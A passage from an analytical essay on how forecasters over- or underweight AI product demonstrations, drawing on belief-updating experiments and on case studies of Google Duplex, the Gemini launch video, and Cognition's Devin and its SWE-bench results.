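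Enke's explanation probably applies less to forecasting platforms than to the general public, because forecasters on those platforms do think of the missing attempts. When Manifold's traders argued over whether GPT-4 had solved the Monty Fall problem, they counted tries and compared settings. But a forecaster who remembers that a demo's maker may have picked the clip still doesn't know how many attempts to assume, and one who makes only a token allowance for selection will still forecast far too high.

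### Weak clips and strong tests

A forecaster who allows for selection still has to judge how strong the remaining evidence is. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky found in 1992 that people pay too much attention to how extreme a result looks and too little to the size of the sample. In one problem, a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but nobody knows which side. Three heads in three spins and ten heads in seventeen are equally good evidence that the coin favours heads, because heads lead tails by three in both cases. Either result should raise a person's confidence that it favours heads from 50% to 77%, but people were much more confident after three heads in three spins than after ten in seventeen.

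An AI launch creates a similar contrast between a short run of perfect results and a long, mixed benchmark record. However, the launch results are weaker evidence than Griffin and Tversky's coin spins, which were a complete record, because a launch may leave out failures.

Augenblick and colleagues, whose market data suggested that prices move too much when the outcome is far off, also ran experiments in which they controlled the strength of the evidence. They told 500 people that a computer had chosen a green or a purple deck of cards with equal probability. One deck contained more diamonds and the other more spades. Participants saw one card and estimated the chance that it came from each deck. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards so that nobody could read off the answer. The likelihood ratio of a single card ranged from about 1.02 to 20.

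Almost everyone moved in the right direction, but people did not distinguish enough between weak and strong evidence. They treated the weakest cards as more than twice as informative as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as informative as they were. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The researchers think that when people know which way evidence points but are unsure how strong it is, they adjust their estimate of its strength toward a moderate value. A launch video fits that description, since it clearly counts in the system's favour but by an unclear amount.

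The curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their results gives an estimate of the error for the clips in the earlier example. On average, people responded to evidence with a log likelihood ratio of *S* as if that log ratio were 0.88 × *S*^0.76.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | A 50% forecast should become | On the fitted curve it becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip, known to be the best of twenty attempts | 1.04 | 51% | 52% |
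| Clip, one or twenty attempts equally likely | 1.6 | 61% | 62% |
| Clip, known to be the only attempt | 5 | 83% | 78% |
| The strongest evidence in the experiment | 20 | 95% | 88% |

A forecaster who treats very weak evidence as twice as strong as it is will be off by only a point. The larger errors are at the bottom of the table, where people respond too little to strong evidence. If this pattern carries over to AI forecasts, a crowd that understands how a clip was chosen will overrate it only slightly, but may well underrate a thorough independent test.

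Viewers of a real clip know less than the people with the cards, though, who could in principle have worked out the right answer. The less a viewer can tell about a clip's strength, the closer her guess should be to the same middling strength every time. If she treated every clip as a likelihood ratio of 1.8, the best clip of twenty would take her to 64% instead of 51%. So the experiment suggests an error of one to about thirteen percentage points, depending on how much viewers can work out about the clip.

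The researchers also tested a task that didn't require arithmetic, asking 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning at various moments of an imaginary game. The fans overreacted to baskets early on, when one basket barely changes a team's chances, and underreacted in the fourth quarter, when it changes them a lot. The switch from overreaction to underreaction came in the third quarter. Knowing the sport did not eliminate these errors, so knowledge of AI may not protect forecasters either. In the card experiments, however, people with more experience of the task made smaller errors, as did people with higher scores on a test of careful reasoning. Regular forecasters are likely to have both advantages.

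Crowds can also cancel out some of their members' errors. If half the forecasters on Metaculus overrate a clip and half underrate it, the community prediction, which is a median, hardly moves. But a median doesn't correct an error that most forecasters share. Augenblick and colleagues point out that people's guesses about the strength of evidence will be correlated if the same features of it catch everyone's attention. A launch video that thousands of people watch on the same afternoon could well have this effect.

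The wording of a forecasting question may matter. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people given the same information reacted too little when inferring the hidden state that had produced a signal, but too much when revising a forecast of a future outcome. "Is this system good?" asks for an inference, while "will this system score 90% by June?" asks for a forecast. Platforms mostly ask for forecasts, so the underreaction common in laboratory tasks with cards and balls may be a poor guide to how their users respond. The result agrees with the excess movement that Augenblick and Rabin found among people forecasting geopolitical events. It is also compatible with the limited-attention model in Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, which predicts overreaction when the environment is complex and the signals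 are noisy, conditions that fit the future of AI well.

### When a correction arrives

False information often continues to shape people's thinking after they have accepted a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In an early experiment from 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read about a fire and its supposed cause, then withdrew the cause. Participants still relied on it when they explained the fire. Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2025), in *Retractions*, cite two later reviews that pooled many such experiments and found that corrections reduce false beliefs but don't eliminate them. Findings that a correction makes people believe the falsehood more strongly have mostly failed to replicate.

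Some of this persistence may be rational. If fact-checkers look only for false reports and withdraw only those, each withdrawal makes the surviving reports a little more credible, so a reader who hears one correction may reasonably keep much of her old belief. In other cases, a correction should do more than cancel the original evidence. For example, if a company faked one video, its other videos deserve less trust too. We can't tell how far a belief should fall without knowing how the checkers chose what to check.

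Gonçalves and colleagues designed an experiment that removes this ambiguity. A computer picks a "truth ball", which is equally likely to be yellow or blue, and puts it in a box with two yellow and two blue "noise balls". It then draws from the box with replacement, showing participants each ball's colour but not whether it is the truth ball. Participants estimate the probability that the truth ball is yellow. One yellow draw should raise the estimate from 50% to 60%. Later in a round, participants may see another ball, or the computer may pick one of the earlier draws at random and reveal whether it was the truth ball. If it was a noise ball, the draw was uninformative, and participants should return to the belief they would have held without it.

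After a ball was withdrawn, participants' estimates did not fully return, staying about 3.2 percentage points from where they would have been if participants had never seen it. A new ball of the opposite colour, which carries the same information as a withdrawal, moved beliefs about twice as far. The researchers recruited 1,212 people for this and several variants of the design, on Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2020 and 2021 and on Prolific in 2024. The result was nearly the same on both websites, and it held regardless of numerical skill or experience with the task. It also held when participants gave no estimate until the end of the round, so reluctance to revise an answer already given can't be the whole explanation.

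The researchers' explanation is that a correction is harder to reason about than ordinary evidence. People can infer something about the truth ball directly from a yellow ball, but to use the message that a draw was noise, they have to recall the draw and work out what they would have thought without it. Participants' answers after a withdrawal were slower, less accurate and more variable. They did better when the withdrawn draw was the latest one, since they could go back to their previous belief.

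The explanation implies that different kinds of bad news about an AI system should have different effects. Learning that the company edited the video only removes evidence, while learning that outsiders tried twenty tasks and the system failed seventeen adds new evidence about the system. Forecasters should find the new evidence easier to use, even apart from its greater strength. Early corrections should also be easier to use than late ones, because within a day or two a forecaster can return to her previous forecast, which the platform has recorded, but after a year she has to separate the video's influence from everything else she has learned.

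Incomplete correction would also distort attempts to measure overweighting. The viewer who took a clip at face value and went from 50% to 83% should drop to 51% when she learns that it was the best of twenty attempts. If she moves only half that far, as the participants did, she stops at 67%, and a researcher who measured her mistake by the size of the drop would find only half of it. Comparing forecasts with the eventual outcomes of many questions avoids this problem but takes longer. People in the experiment also responded less to new draws after a withdrawal than before it, which would slow a crowd's recovery.

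*Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) is closer to product videos than the experiments with balls in a box, because it used videos and enthusiastic descriptions. Its 1,500 participants estimated what share of analysts had given an imaginary company a positive evaluation, starting from 50%. They saw one analyst's recommendation, either on its own or with a short speech about the company's quality or failings. Half of the participants read this as text, and half watched an AI-generated animated analyst say it. They then learned either that the recommendation was relevant or that it was about a different company and therefore worthless.

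After people learned that a bare recommendation was worthless, their estimates remained 1.3 points from 50%, in the direction of the recommendation. When the recommendation came with a speech, they remained 4.2 points away. This remaining effect of a speech was 5.2 points in the video group and 3.3 in the text group. But the video group also retained more of the effect of the bare recommendation, and the extra effect of adding a speech did not differ significantly between the two groups. That fits the older finding that vivid presentation matters less than people assume.

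An early warning did not help in a further experiment with 1,000 people. Musolff and colleagues told participants that the information was worthless before showing it to them, and the speech still moved estimates by 3.5 points. About a third of the effect came from people who said that the story had not influenced them. People were also more confident after a worthless story than after a worthless recommendation, even though they were further from the right answer. When the researchers replaced the one-sided speeches with neutral ones, the difference between stories and bare recommendations mostly disappeared. A screen recording without commentary may therefore have a smaller lasting effect than a launch film with a presenter and music.

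An error of four points is small compared with the twenty or so that a viewer can be off by after forgetting about unpublished attempts. It would still show up in a crowd forecast, because the researchers found it in every sex, age and education group they examined, and a median does not remove an error that nearly everyone makes. Unlike these participants, forecasters can guard against it by comparing their estimates with those of people who never watched the video.

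### Generalising from an AI's answers

None of the experiments described so far asked people about an AI system. With AI, a viewer must also guess what success on one task implies about others, and the best evidence on how people do this comes from their judgements of language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked whether they wanted to revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two well-known benchmarks.

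For most random pairs of questions, seeing the machine's answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. A correct answer about a television comedy, for instance, did not affect their expectations about arithmetic. This counts against the idea that people conclude from one impressive answer that the machine can do anything. To find pairs that did change expectations, the researchers had to train a program to predict them and then show people more of those pairs.

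Failures changed minds more often than successes. By the program's estimate, people revise their expectations about another question 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. People don't raise their expectations for hard chemistry when a model gets an easy question about colours right, but they often lower them when it gets the easy question wrong. A launch video that contains only successes therefore leaves out the evidence that people respond to most. An independent test that includes failures should have more influence than the experiments with balls and cards suggest.

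The respondents' expectations were sensible but often wrong, because the models' abilities did not follow the same pattern as people's. After seeing Llama-2, a model from Meta, answer an economics question correctly, people became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then failed. In another case, the model worked out which position a player held at the end of an imaginary football match, but got an almost identical problem wrong.

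These mistakes can make a better model more misleading. Vafa and colleagues used their program to predict what people would expect of eight models after seeing one answer from each, then checked how well those expectations fitted each model. When overconfidence and underconfidence counted equally, the expectations fitted GPT-4, the strongest of the eight, better than any other model. They fitted it worst when wrongly trusting a model counted about a hundred times as heavily as wrongly distrusting it, though the scores then ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the best model. Forecasters are in a similar position when a question requires a system to succeed 90% or 99% of the time, because the more serious error is then to assume reliability from a few good answers.

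This survey is closer to an AI launch than experiments with balls or imaginary companies are, but it has two weaknesses as evidence about forecasters. Respondents saw a single answer from an unnamed model, with no reputation, price or benchmark score. The models date from around 2023, and people have used much better ones since. The researchers expect people's ways of generalising to change as they learn more about what the models can do.

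Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux argue in *Human Learning about AI* (2024) that people make such mistakes because they assume that whatever is hard for a human is hard for an AI. In their laboratory experiments, people concluded too much from an AI's success on a task that humans find difficult and from its failure on one that humans find easy. The mistake is natural, since a person who can solve an olympiad problem can nearly always add up a bill. It gives a company a good reason to demonstrate a difficult task instead of a typical one, because viewers will assume the AI can also do easier tasks. A critic who finds one absurd failure also benefits, because viewers will assume the AI fails at harder tasks too.

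People also seem to project human preferences onto AI. Participants in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) predicted the choices OpenAI's GPT-4o would make on behalf of a human user. Their average predictions were much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. A forecaster who projects in this way would trust an AI agent after a good demonstration for the same reasons she would trust a competent colleague, and those reasons may not apply to the agent.

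Other recent work varies how an AI system is described instead of what people see it do. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that effect, and *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tests for a similar one from describing AI in human terms. Both are more relevant to the script of a launch video than to its footage. A viewer may credit a system with feelings because a presenter calls it a friend, without changing their forecast of whether it will pass a particular test next year.

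## Google Duplex and the Gemini launch video

In the laboratory, the experimenter decides when to withdraw a false report. After a product launch, journalists, customers and sometimes social media users have to find out what the demonstration left out, and the time this takes varies a lot. In 2018, Google played recordings of Duplex, a program that phones businesses to make bookings. Google took a year to say how many of its customers' calls people had made or stepped in to complete. The main facts about its Gemini video came out in about a day.

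### The Duplex recordings

On 8 May 2018, at Google's developer conference, chief executive Sundar Pichai played two phone calls made by a computer, one to a hair salon and one to a restaurant. He told the audience beforehand that they would hear Google's assistant "actually calling a real salon to schedule an appointment for you". The computer's voice paused and said "um", and the receptionist did not know she was talking to a machine, according to Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along*.

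Google's blog post of the same day, *Google Duplex*, was more careful. Leviathan and Matias (2018) explained that the program could talk naturally only in "closed domains", narrow kinds of conversation in which Google had trained it extensively. They described the recordings as conversations between a fully automatic system and real businesses, but also wrote that Duplex completed "the majority" of its tasks without human involvement and signalled to a human operator when it could not finish one. When Google trained it on a new kind of call, operators listened in and could change its behaviour during the call. The post gave no success rate beyond "the majority", which could mean 51% or 99%.

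Nine days later, Axios' *What Google isn't telling us about its AI demo* (2018) gave several reasons to doubt the recordings. Neither business gave its name on answering or asked for the customer's number, and there seemed to be no background noise from hair dryers or clattering plates. Axios called more than two dozen salons and restaurants, and every one gave its name immediately. Axios then asked Google which businesses were in the recordings, promising in writing not to publish their names, and whether anyone had edited the calls. A spokeswoman declined to name the businesses and said she would check about the editing, but she still had not answered more than a day after a reminder.

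Google's post included a photograph of two Duplex engineers eating a meal that the program had booked. Gruber (2018), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, asked his Twitter followers where the engineers were sitting. Within 22 minutes, one follower identified the restaurant as Hong's Gourmet in Saratoga, California, from the sign of a neighbouring sushi restaurant reflected in the glass of a picture on the wall. PhoneArena's *Was the Google Duplex demo at Google I/O faked?* reports that an employee of Hong's Gourmet said Google had made the call without warning the restaurant. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Google had edited the recordings to hide the names of both businesses.

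PhoneArena assumed that Hong's Gourmet was the restaurant Pichai's audience had heard, but Google's post links the photograph to a separate call. The employee's account therefore supports the claim that Duplex had booked a table at a real restaurant at least once, but it doesn't show how many calls Google recorded before choosing two for the stage.

Axios was right to suspect that Google had edited the Duplex recordings, but the edit hardly matters to a forecaster, because removing a salon's name does not make the program look more capable. Google had an ordinary reason for its silence. The employee at Hong's Gourmet told PhoneArena that Google had promised to keep the restaurant's name private. The theory of disclosure recommends assuming the worst about a silent company, but anyone who concluded from Google's silence that it had invented the calls would have been wrong.

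### Reporters answer the phone

In late June, Google took over a Thai restaurant in New York and a hummus shop near its headquarters for a day and invited reporters to play the employee who takes bookings. Gruber (2018) collected their accounts. A Google representative asked the reporters for details such as the time and the number of guests and typed them into a computer, and the phone rang. The reporters could steer the conversation however they liked. Ron Amadeo of Ars Technica wrote that some had tried to confuse Duplex and that it "worked flawlessly within the very limited scope of a restaurant reservation".

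Lauren Goode of Wired confused Duplex. When she refused a 7:30 booking and offered 7:45, it repeated "7:30". She also asked about allergies and a high chair, and eventually another voice came on and completed the reservation. Goode thought this voice was also a machine until a Google employee told her it was a person. Engadget (2018) describes a reporter who put on a thick accent, claimed to run a pizza parlour and asked whether the diner wanted a tiramisu that needed advance preparation. Duplex handed the call to a human operator, who also had trouble understanding the question.

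These trials were better evidence than the recordings because the reporters controlled half of each conversation, but they were not independent tests. Google picked the task and the restaurants, did not let reporters record the calls, and did not demonstrate haircut bookings. The reservations were simple, such as a table for four at nine o'clock the following Thursday. Pressman (2018), in *Google's Duplex AI Proves Its Powers and Limitations*, notes that nobody tried having it order a dish such as the lemongrass pork chop.

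Google also reported that Duplex succeeded four times out of five without a human operator's help, a figure it had not given at the launch. Scott Huffman, the vice president of engineering for Google Assistant, conceded that the stage demonstration had "maybe made it look a little too polished".

At a success rate of four in five, showing only successful calls would hide few failures. Google would need 1.25 calls on average to get a good recording, and two calls would be enough 96% of the time. If the figure was right, a forecaster who concluded from the recordings that Duplex could usually book a table would not have given them too much weight. But the figure came from Google, and Scientific American reports that in the testing that summer, Duplex worked only with customers and businesses that Google had chosen and that knew they were taking part.

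Viewers were more likely to be wrong if they assumed Duplex would be as fluent in other conversations. Google had trained it on three kinds of call, about holiday hours, restaurant tables and haircuts, and had said in the post that it could not hold more general conversations. The voice was also misleading on this point, because listeners could take an "um" as a sign of thought. Huffman told The Verge that many people had hung up on earlier, more robotic versions, so Google added the hesitations to keep the conversation going. They also covered the time the program needed to process a difficult reply.

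### Who was making the calls

Gruber doubted in June 2018 that Duplex would ever be widely available. He argued that if one call in five failed, Google would need a very large number of operators to support a feature that brought in no revenue. Nick Fox, the Google executive in charge of Duplex, said it was "quite a long way from launch".

By November, Google was releasing Duplex to a small group of Pixel owners in Atlanta, New York, Phoenix and San Francisco. VentureBeat recorded one of the first calls and published the video with a column complaining that the voice sounded too human, though the columnist wrote that he had watched the video so often that he'd convinced himself it didn't. Google then explained that the caller was a person. Some calls were part of a "manual baseline" that people made from start to finish, and only the automated calls began with a disclosure that they were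 automated.

Google extended Duplex to more of the United States in March 2019. According to Fortune (2019), the assistant first looked for a table through online booking partners and called the restaurant only if that failed.

*Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (The New York Times, 2019) reported a fuller count from Google that May, a year after the launch. About 25% of Duplex calls started with a human caller, and a person stepped in on about 15% of the calls that the automated system started. People therefore made or joined about 36% of all calls, and the program handled the other 64% alone.

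The reporters had also tried the service with more than a dozen restaurants. Several took bookings only for parties of ten or more, and the reporters got four reservations, three of them made by human callers. When a waiter asked one of these callers, a man with an Irish accent, whether he was a robot, the man laughed and said no. The waiter described the call as "perfectly human", and Google confirmed that the caller was a person.

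The Times concluded that humans still largely operated Duplex, but its four bookings are too few to show this. Three of them started with a person. If people start a quarter of all calls, at least three out of four would start with a person only about 5% of the time. However, two of the three human calls went to the same Tibetan restaurant, where Google said it might have used a person because it lacked signs that the restaurant took reservations. Counted by restaurant, people handled two out of three, which would happen about 16% of the time by chance. Google's own figures suggest that Duplex did most of the work but needed a great deal of human help.

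Google said it sometimes used people because it was unsure whether a business accepted bookings or suspected that the customer was a spammer, so not every human call was a failure of the program. The 15% is closer to a failure rate. Google's figure in 2018 was 20%, though those calls went to a hand-picked group. In the one booking Duplex made for the Times by itself, the manager of a Korean restaurant repeatedly asked for the date and party size, then asked whether there would be children. The program replied that it was booking for a client and wasn't sure. A year earlier, a similar question about a high chair had helped cause the program to fail.

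The Times also wrote that Google had presented Duplex without mentioning human intervention. That is a fair criticism of the stage show, but Google's blog post had mentioned the operators on the first day. Google withheld how often it needed them, which a forecaster would have wanted to know.

How much the Duplex recordings misled people depends on what they were trying to predict. If a forecasting site had asked in May 2018 whether some members of the public would be able to use Duplex within a year, the answer would have been yes, and people who dismissed the recordings as a stunt would have lost points. But the answer would have been no if the question had required Duplex to complete 90% of its calls alone. The recordings provided much more evidence about whether the public would get access than about how often Duplex could complete calls without help.

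### What the Gemini video showed

In a December 2023 column about a new Google video, Bloomberg's Parmy Olson cited Duplex as an example of uncanny Google technology that "didn't go anywhere". The video, "Hands-on with Gemini: Interacting with multimodal AI", came out on 6 December. Multimodal AI handles several kinds of input, such as text, pictures and sound. In the video a person draws, plays with cups and points at a map while chatting aloud with the system, which answers as if it were watching. Pichai shared the video the same day and wrote that the best way to understand Gemini's abilities was "to see them in action". It had about a million views after a day.

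Kelley Drye, a law firm that advises advertisers, describes three places where Google had disclosed how it made the video, each of which fewer viewers would reach than the last. The words "Sequences shortened throughout" appeared on screen at the start. The description beneath the video, which viewers had to expand by clicking "more", said that delays and answers had been shortened. It also linked to a post for software developers, *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), which reproduced many of the real prompts. Only viewers who followed that link would learn that Google had given the model photographs and typed text.

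The rock, paper, scissors scene shows how much this changed. Nearly three minutes into the video, a hand silently makes a few gestures and the system identifies the game. In Chen's post, the model first receives a separate photograph of each gesture. It correctly describes the open hand, but describes the fist as a person knocking on a wooden door and the two raised fingers as a gesture that commonly stands for the number two. It identifies the game only after Google puts all three gestures into a single picture and asks what the person is doing, adding "Hint: it's a game."

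The video leaves out both the hint and the model's misreading of the fist as a knock on a door. That mistake is useful evidence for a forecaster because it shows that the model did not recognise the game from single gestures. The hint rules out almost every other interpretation of the three hand positions. The scene therefore supports only the existence claim that the model could match three labelled poses to a famous game, which is much weaker than the claim it appears to support.

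The BBC and TechCrunch compared more of the video with the post and with Google's statements, and found similar gaps.

| Scene | What a viewer sees | What Google gave the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber duck | The person squeezes the duck and mentions the squeak, and the system identifies it | A still picture, then a typed explanation that the duck squeaks when squeezed |
| Cups | The system follows a paper ball while the person swaps the cups | The ball's position, two worked examples of a swap, then stills of a new swap |
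| Planets | The person asks whether three drawings are in the correct order | The question, with an instruction to consider the distance from the sun |
| Map | The system seems to invent a game of guessing countries | The rules of the game and a sample round about Greenland |

Chen's post also gives more information about reliability than the video does. He writes that Gemini did not always follow the cups correctly and that swapping two empty cups sometimes caused mistakes, but he doesn't give a rate. The post doesn't explain the video's opening scene, in which the system comments on a drawing as it changes from a squiggle into a duck, and TechCrunch's reporter began to doubt that scene as well.

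### Google's defence

Google admitted to Olson, and then to the BBC, that it had used still frames and typed prompts to make the video. It also told the BBC that the prompts and outputs were real. Google asked TechCrunch to change the word "faked" in its headline, but TechCrunch did not.

Oriol Vinyals, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, defended the video on 7 December. Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* (2023) reports that he repeated that the video was real and had been shortened. He also wrote that it illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like". This described possible future products, whereas most viewers had taken the video for a recording of an existing one.

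Android Authority's *Google's Gemini AI is impressive, but that viral demo isn't completely real* (2023) describes another clip, which Vinyals posted to show the real process. Google first instructed the model to pay attention to the order of the objects, then gave it a still picture and a typed question. The model answered in writing after four or five seconds. TechCrunch noted that the question about the planets no longer included the hint about the sun. However, Google had told the model in advance that it was an expert on planets.

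Four days after Vinyals's post, Sissie Hsiao said the video was "completely real". Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, reports that she pointed to the notice about shortening as proof that Google had been open about its edits. Her defence is accurate about the answers, and even TechCrunch accepted that Gemini seemed to have written them. It is weaker on the prompts, because the voice in the video reads out prompts that Google really used but omits the hints that went with some of them, which gives viewers a false idea of the task.

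A reader commenting under the Tom's Hardware article defended Google by arguing that the model had still done the reasoning, and that Google had merely left out the steps that turn speech into text and video into pictures. This is a good argument for the speech. Duplex was already transcribing phone calls in 2018, so typing the questions made the task little easier. The argument is weaker for the video, because someone at Google decided which moments of the footage mattered and put the three hand positions side by side. A system that watches live video has to do that itself, and in the rock, paper, scissors scene it's a large part of the problem.

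Olson also questioned which model the video showed. Google didn't specify it in the video, but she thought it was probably Gemini Ultra, the largest version, which the company had not yet released. People who tried Gemini that week got the smaller Gemini Pro. Even if the whole video was genuine, someone forecasting what the public could do with Google's chatbot by the end of the month had to discount it because it probably showed a different model.

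The Gemini launch offers limited evidence about overweighting because the correction came so quickly. The post with the prompts was online from the start, and Olson's column followed within a day. Bouchard (2023), in *Google DeepMind releases Gemini*, shared the video on launch day as "fun and impressive" on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people follow AI forecasts, and eventually added a warning that it was potentially misleading. On the morning of 8 December, a commenter was perplexed that so much of "Tech Twitter" had thought the release a major advance. Two days later, another replied that the people around him seemed to have reacted in a reasonably measured way. A forecast that rose on Wednesday evening and fell on Friday would show the effect of the correction, but not where the forecast would have settled without it.

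### The advertising inquiry

The National Advertising Division, which monitors American advertising for the non-profit BBB National Programs, also asked whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video, and how fast. Google agreed to unlist the video, which removes it from search results, and not to post it on other channels. People can still watch it alongside the post that explains how Google made it. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024) announced the outcome on 12 September.

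The division did not examine the claims on their merits, so it did not rule that Google had deceived anyone, although it will treat the claims as if it had recommended that Google drop them. Kelley Drye adds that the division did not think the video would mislead people who saw it together with the post. The inquiry came too late to matter to forecasters, since it added no facts about the system beyond those Olson and the BBC had published nine months earlier.

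### From the video to the product

Google's next big Gemini demonstration, in February 2024, raised the older problem of cherry-picking. Vinyals showed reporters a recording in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, a newer model, found the scene in a silent Buster Keaton film where a pawn ticket appears and explained why it mattered to the plot. When reporters asked, he implied that Google may have chosen the examples over similar attempts that had gone less well, according to *Google unveils a more capable Gemini Pro AI* (Kahn, 2024), but he did not say how many attempts there had been. He also said that the model made things up about as often as earlier versions did, but gave no rate.

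Later demonstrations addressed the complaint about editing. Google DeepMind's *Project Astra*, about a prototype assistant that talks about what a phone's camera shows, states that the company filmed every clip in real time and in one continuous take. Filming this way rules out most of the problems with the 2023 video, but the team could still have filmed many takes and published only the best.

Google released the abilities shown in the 2023 video in stages. On 13 August 2024, it announced that paying subscribers with Android phones could hold a free-flowing spoken conversation with Gemini in English (Hsiao 2024, *Gemini makes your mobile device a powerful AI assistant*). That version, Gemini Live, had no camera. In December 2024, Google let software developers build programs that combine live sound and video (Solovyev and Basu Mallick 2024, *Gemini 2.0*). The developer Simon Willison filmed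 himself on an iPhone talking with Gemini about the objects in front of his camera (The Decoder, *Google's Gemini 2.0 can hold real-time conversations over video*). An outsider had now recorded the interaction that Google had reconstructed a year earlier, though setting it up took some technical skill.

Ordinary customers waited longer for the live camera. Some subscribers noticed it on 22 March 2025, according to 9to5Google's *Google is still rolling out Astra camera and screen sharing* (2025). Google extended it on 7 April to everyone using the Gemini app on a Pixel 9 or Samsung Galaxy S25, according to Sheth's *5 ways to use Gemini Live with camera and screen sharing* (2025). At its developer conference that spring, Google made it free on Android phones and iPhones (Google, *Gemini gets more personal, proactive and powerful*).

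A product that let users talk to Gemini about live pictures reached its first subscribers less than sixteen months after the December 2023 video. A forecaster who believed the video and expected anyone with a phone to be able to do this within a few months would have been about a year too early, and one who concluded from the correction that Google was nowhere near such a product would also have been wrong.

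## Devin and Sora

Two launches in early 2024 showed real AI output, unlike Google's Gemini video, which depicted a conversation that never took place. The start-up Cognition published recordings of its AI programmer, Devin, and OpenAI published clips made by its video generator, Sora. Critics asked how the companies had picked their examples and how much of the work humans had done.

### Devin's launch

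Cognition, which then had about ten employees, introduced Devin on 12 March 2024. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Scott Wu (2024), the company's chief executive, described a program that takes a request in ordinary language, then plans and carries out the work with its own command line, code editor and web browser. The post included recordings of Devin at work. In one, it built and published a website, adding features as the user asked for them. In another, it set up the training of a language model from only a link to some research code. In a third, it fixed a bug in SymPy, a widely used algebra program. Wu also wrote that Cognition had given Devin "real jobs on Upwork", a website where clients hire freelancers, and that it could do them.

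Few people could check any of this, because Cognition gave access to a select group and put everyone else on a waiting list. The public mostly had to rely on the videos and endorsements. *Anatomy of a Viral Product Video* (2025) counted 15 endorsements that Cognition reposted on launch day, from people with about three million followers combined. Only five of the 15 showed signs of having tried Devin. Investors raised their valuation of the company from $350 million to $2 billion within about a month.

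People who follow AI closely reacted differently to Devin. *Breakthrough in AI agents on Devin*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it "a quantum leap over known past efforts". In *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs*, an issue of his newsletter for software engineers, Gergely wrote that Devin looked like an unfinished prototype and pointed out that, by Cognition's own account, it had solved only about one in seven problems in a standard test. Both judgements were reasonable and compatible with that result.

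### One problem in seven

The benchmark was SWE-bench, which consists of 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests ("issues") posted on GitHub for popular open-source Python programs. For each issue, a programmer had already written a fix and added a test that failed before the fix and passed afterwards. The AI system gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It scores a point only if all the tests then pass.

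According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), the company ran Devin on a random quarter of the benchmark, 570 problems, to save time. Devin solved 79, or 13.86%. Using a quarter of the benchmark reduced precision only slightly, because a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

The comparison with earlier systems is harder to interpret because researchers had tested language models in two ways. In the "assisted" setting, they told the model which files to edit, and the best one, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 4.80%. In the "unassisted" setting, a search program selected files likely to be relevant, and the best score was 1.96%. Devin's score is seven times the best unassisted result but not quite three times the best assisted one. Wu's post gave both earlier scores, with the 1.96% first.

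Devin's situation matched neither setting. Nobody told it which files to edit, but it could explore the whole code base, run its own code, read the errors and try again for up to 45 minutes. Cognition acknowledged that neither comparison was strict and used the higher baseline in its chart. It also found that 72% of Devin's successes took more than ten minutes, which suggests that retrying accounted for much of the advantage. The source of the gain hardly matters for forecasting what AI products would soon do, but comparing 13.86% with 1.96% exaggerates the progress in the underlying language models.

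Cognition ran the test itself but gave outsiders a good deal to check. It published Devin's code edits and the scoring program. It described two failures in detail, including one in which Devin had to change every dataset in a program and missed two. It said it had deleted later versions of the code from Devin's environment and checked the successful runs for signs that Devin had found the answers online. It also conceded that Devin's underlying models had probably seen the programs during training, as had the competing models.

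One experiment in the report suggests that SWE-bench understated what Devin could do with clear instructions. Devin solved 23 of 100 problems when Cognition gave it the final tests along with the issue. Some problems are almost impossible without the tests, such as one whose test checks for an exact error message that isn't in the issue.

The SymPy bug in the launch video was also a SWE-bench problem, so viewers could learn how many times Devin had failed on tasks of the same kind. Viewers of demonstrations almost never get that information. In the sample, Devin failed 491 times and succeeded 79 times, so anyone who read those figures had no reason to think the clip showed a typical attempt.

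### The Upwork job

There was no such figure for Upwork. In April 2024, Carl Brown, a programmer with decades of experience who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared Cognition's Upwork video with the client's advertisement and the code involved.

He started with the client's request, which was for help running someone else's published image-recognition models on a server rented from Amazon. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* quotes the advertisement, which asked for "detailed instructions" for doing this and an estimate for the job. Cognition gave Devin only the opening sentence, which said that the client wanted to use the models, and told it to figure out the rest. Devin wrote and debugged code, ran a model and compiled a report on the results. That may have been a fair response to the sentence it got, but it wasn't what the client had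 asked for.

The video shows Devin finding and fixing errors that a casual viewer would assume were in the client's code. Brown found that the files with the errors weren't in the published code. Devin had created them and was correcting its own mistakes. Brown also found the files unnecessary, since the instructions that came with the models still worked after a change to one line. This matters more to a forecaster than the mismatch with the advertisement, because a long list of completed steps makes a job look difficult, and Devin had created most of the difficulty itself.

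The last point was how long Devin took. prog.world's *Devin AI* gives the video's timestamps as 15:24 for the first message and 21:41 for the last, a little over six hours apart. Brown took about half an hour to do what the client had asked. The six hours may include time Devin spent waiting for a reply, and an AI that takes a day can still cost less than an engineer who takes an hour. But the edited video gives no sense of the delay.

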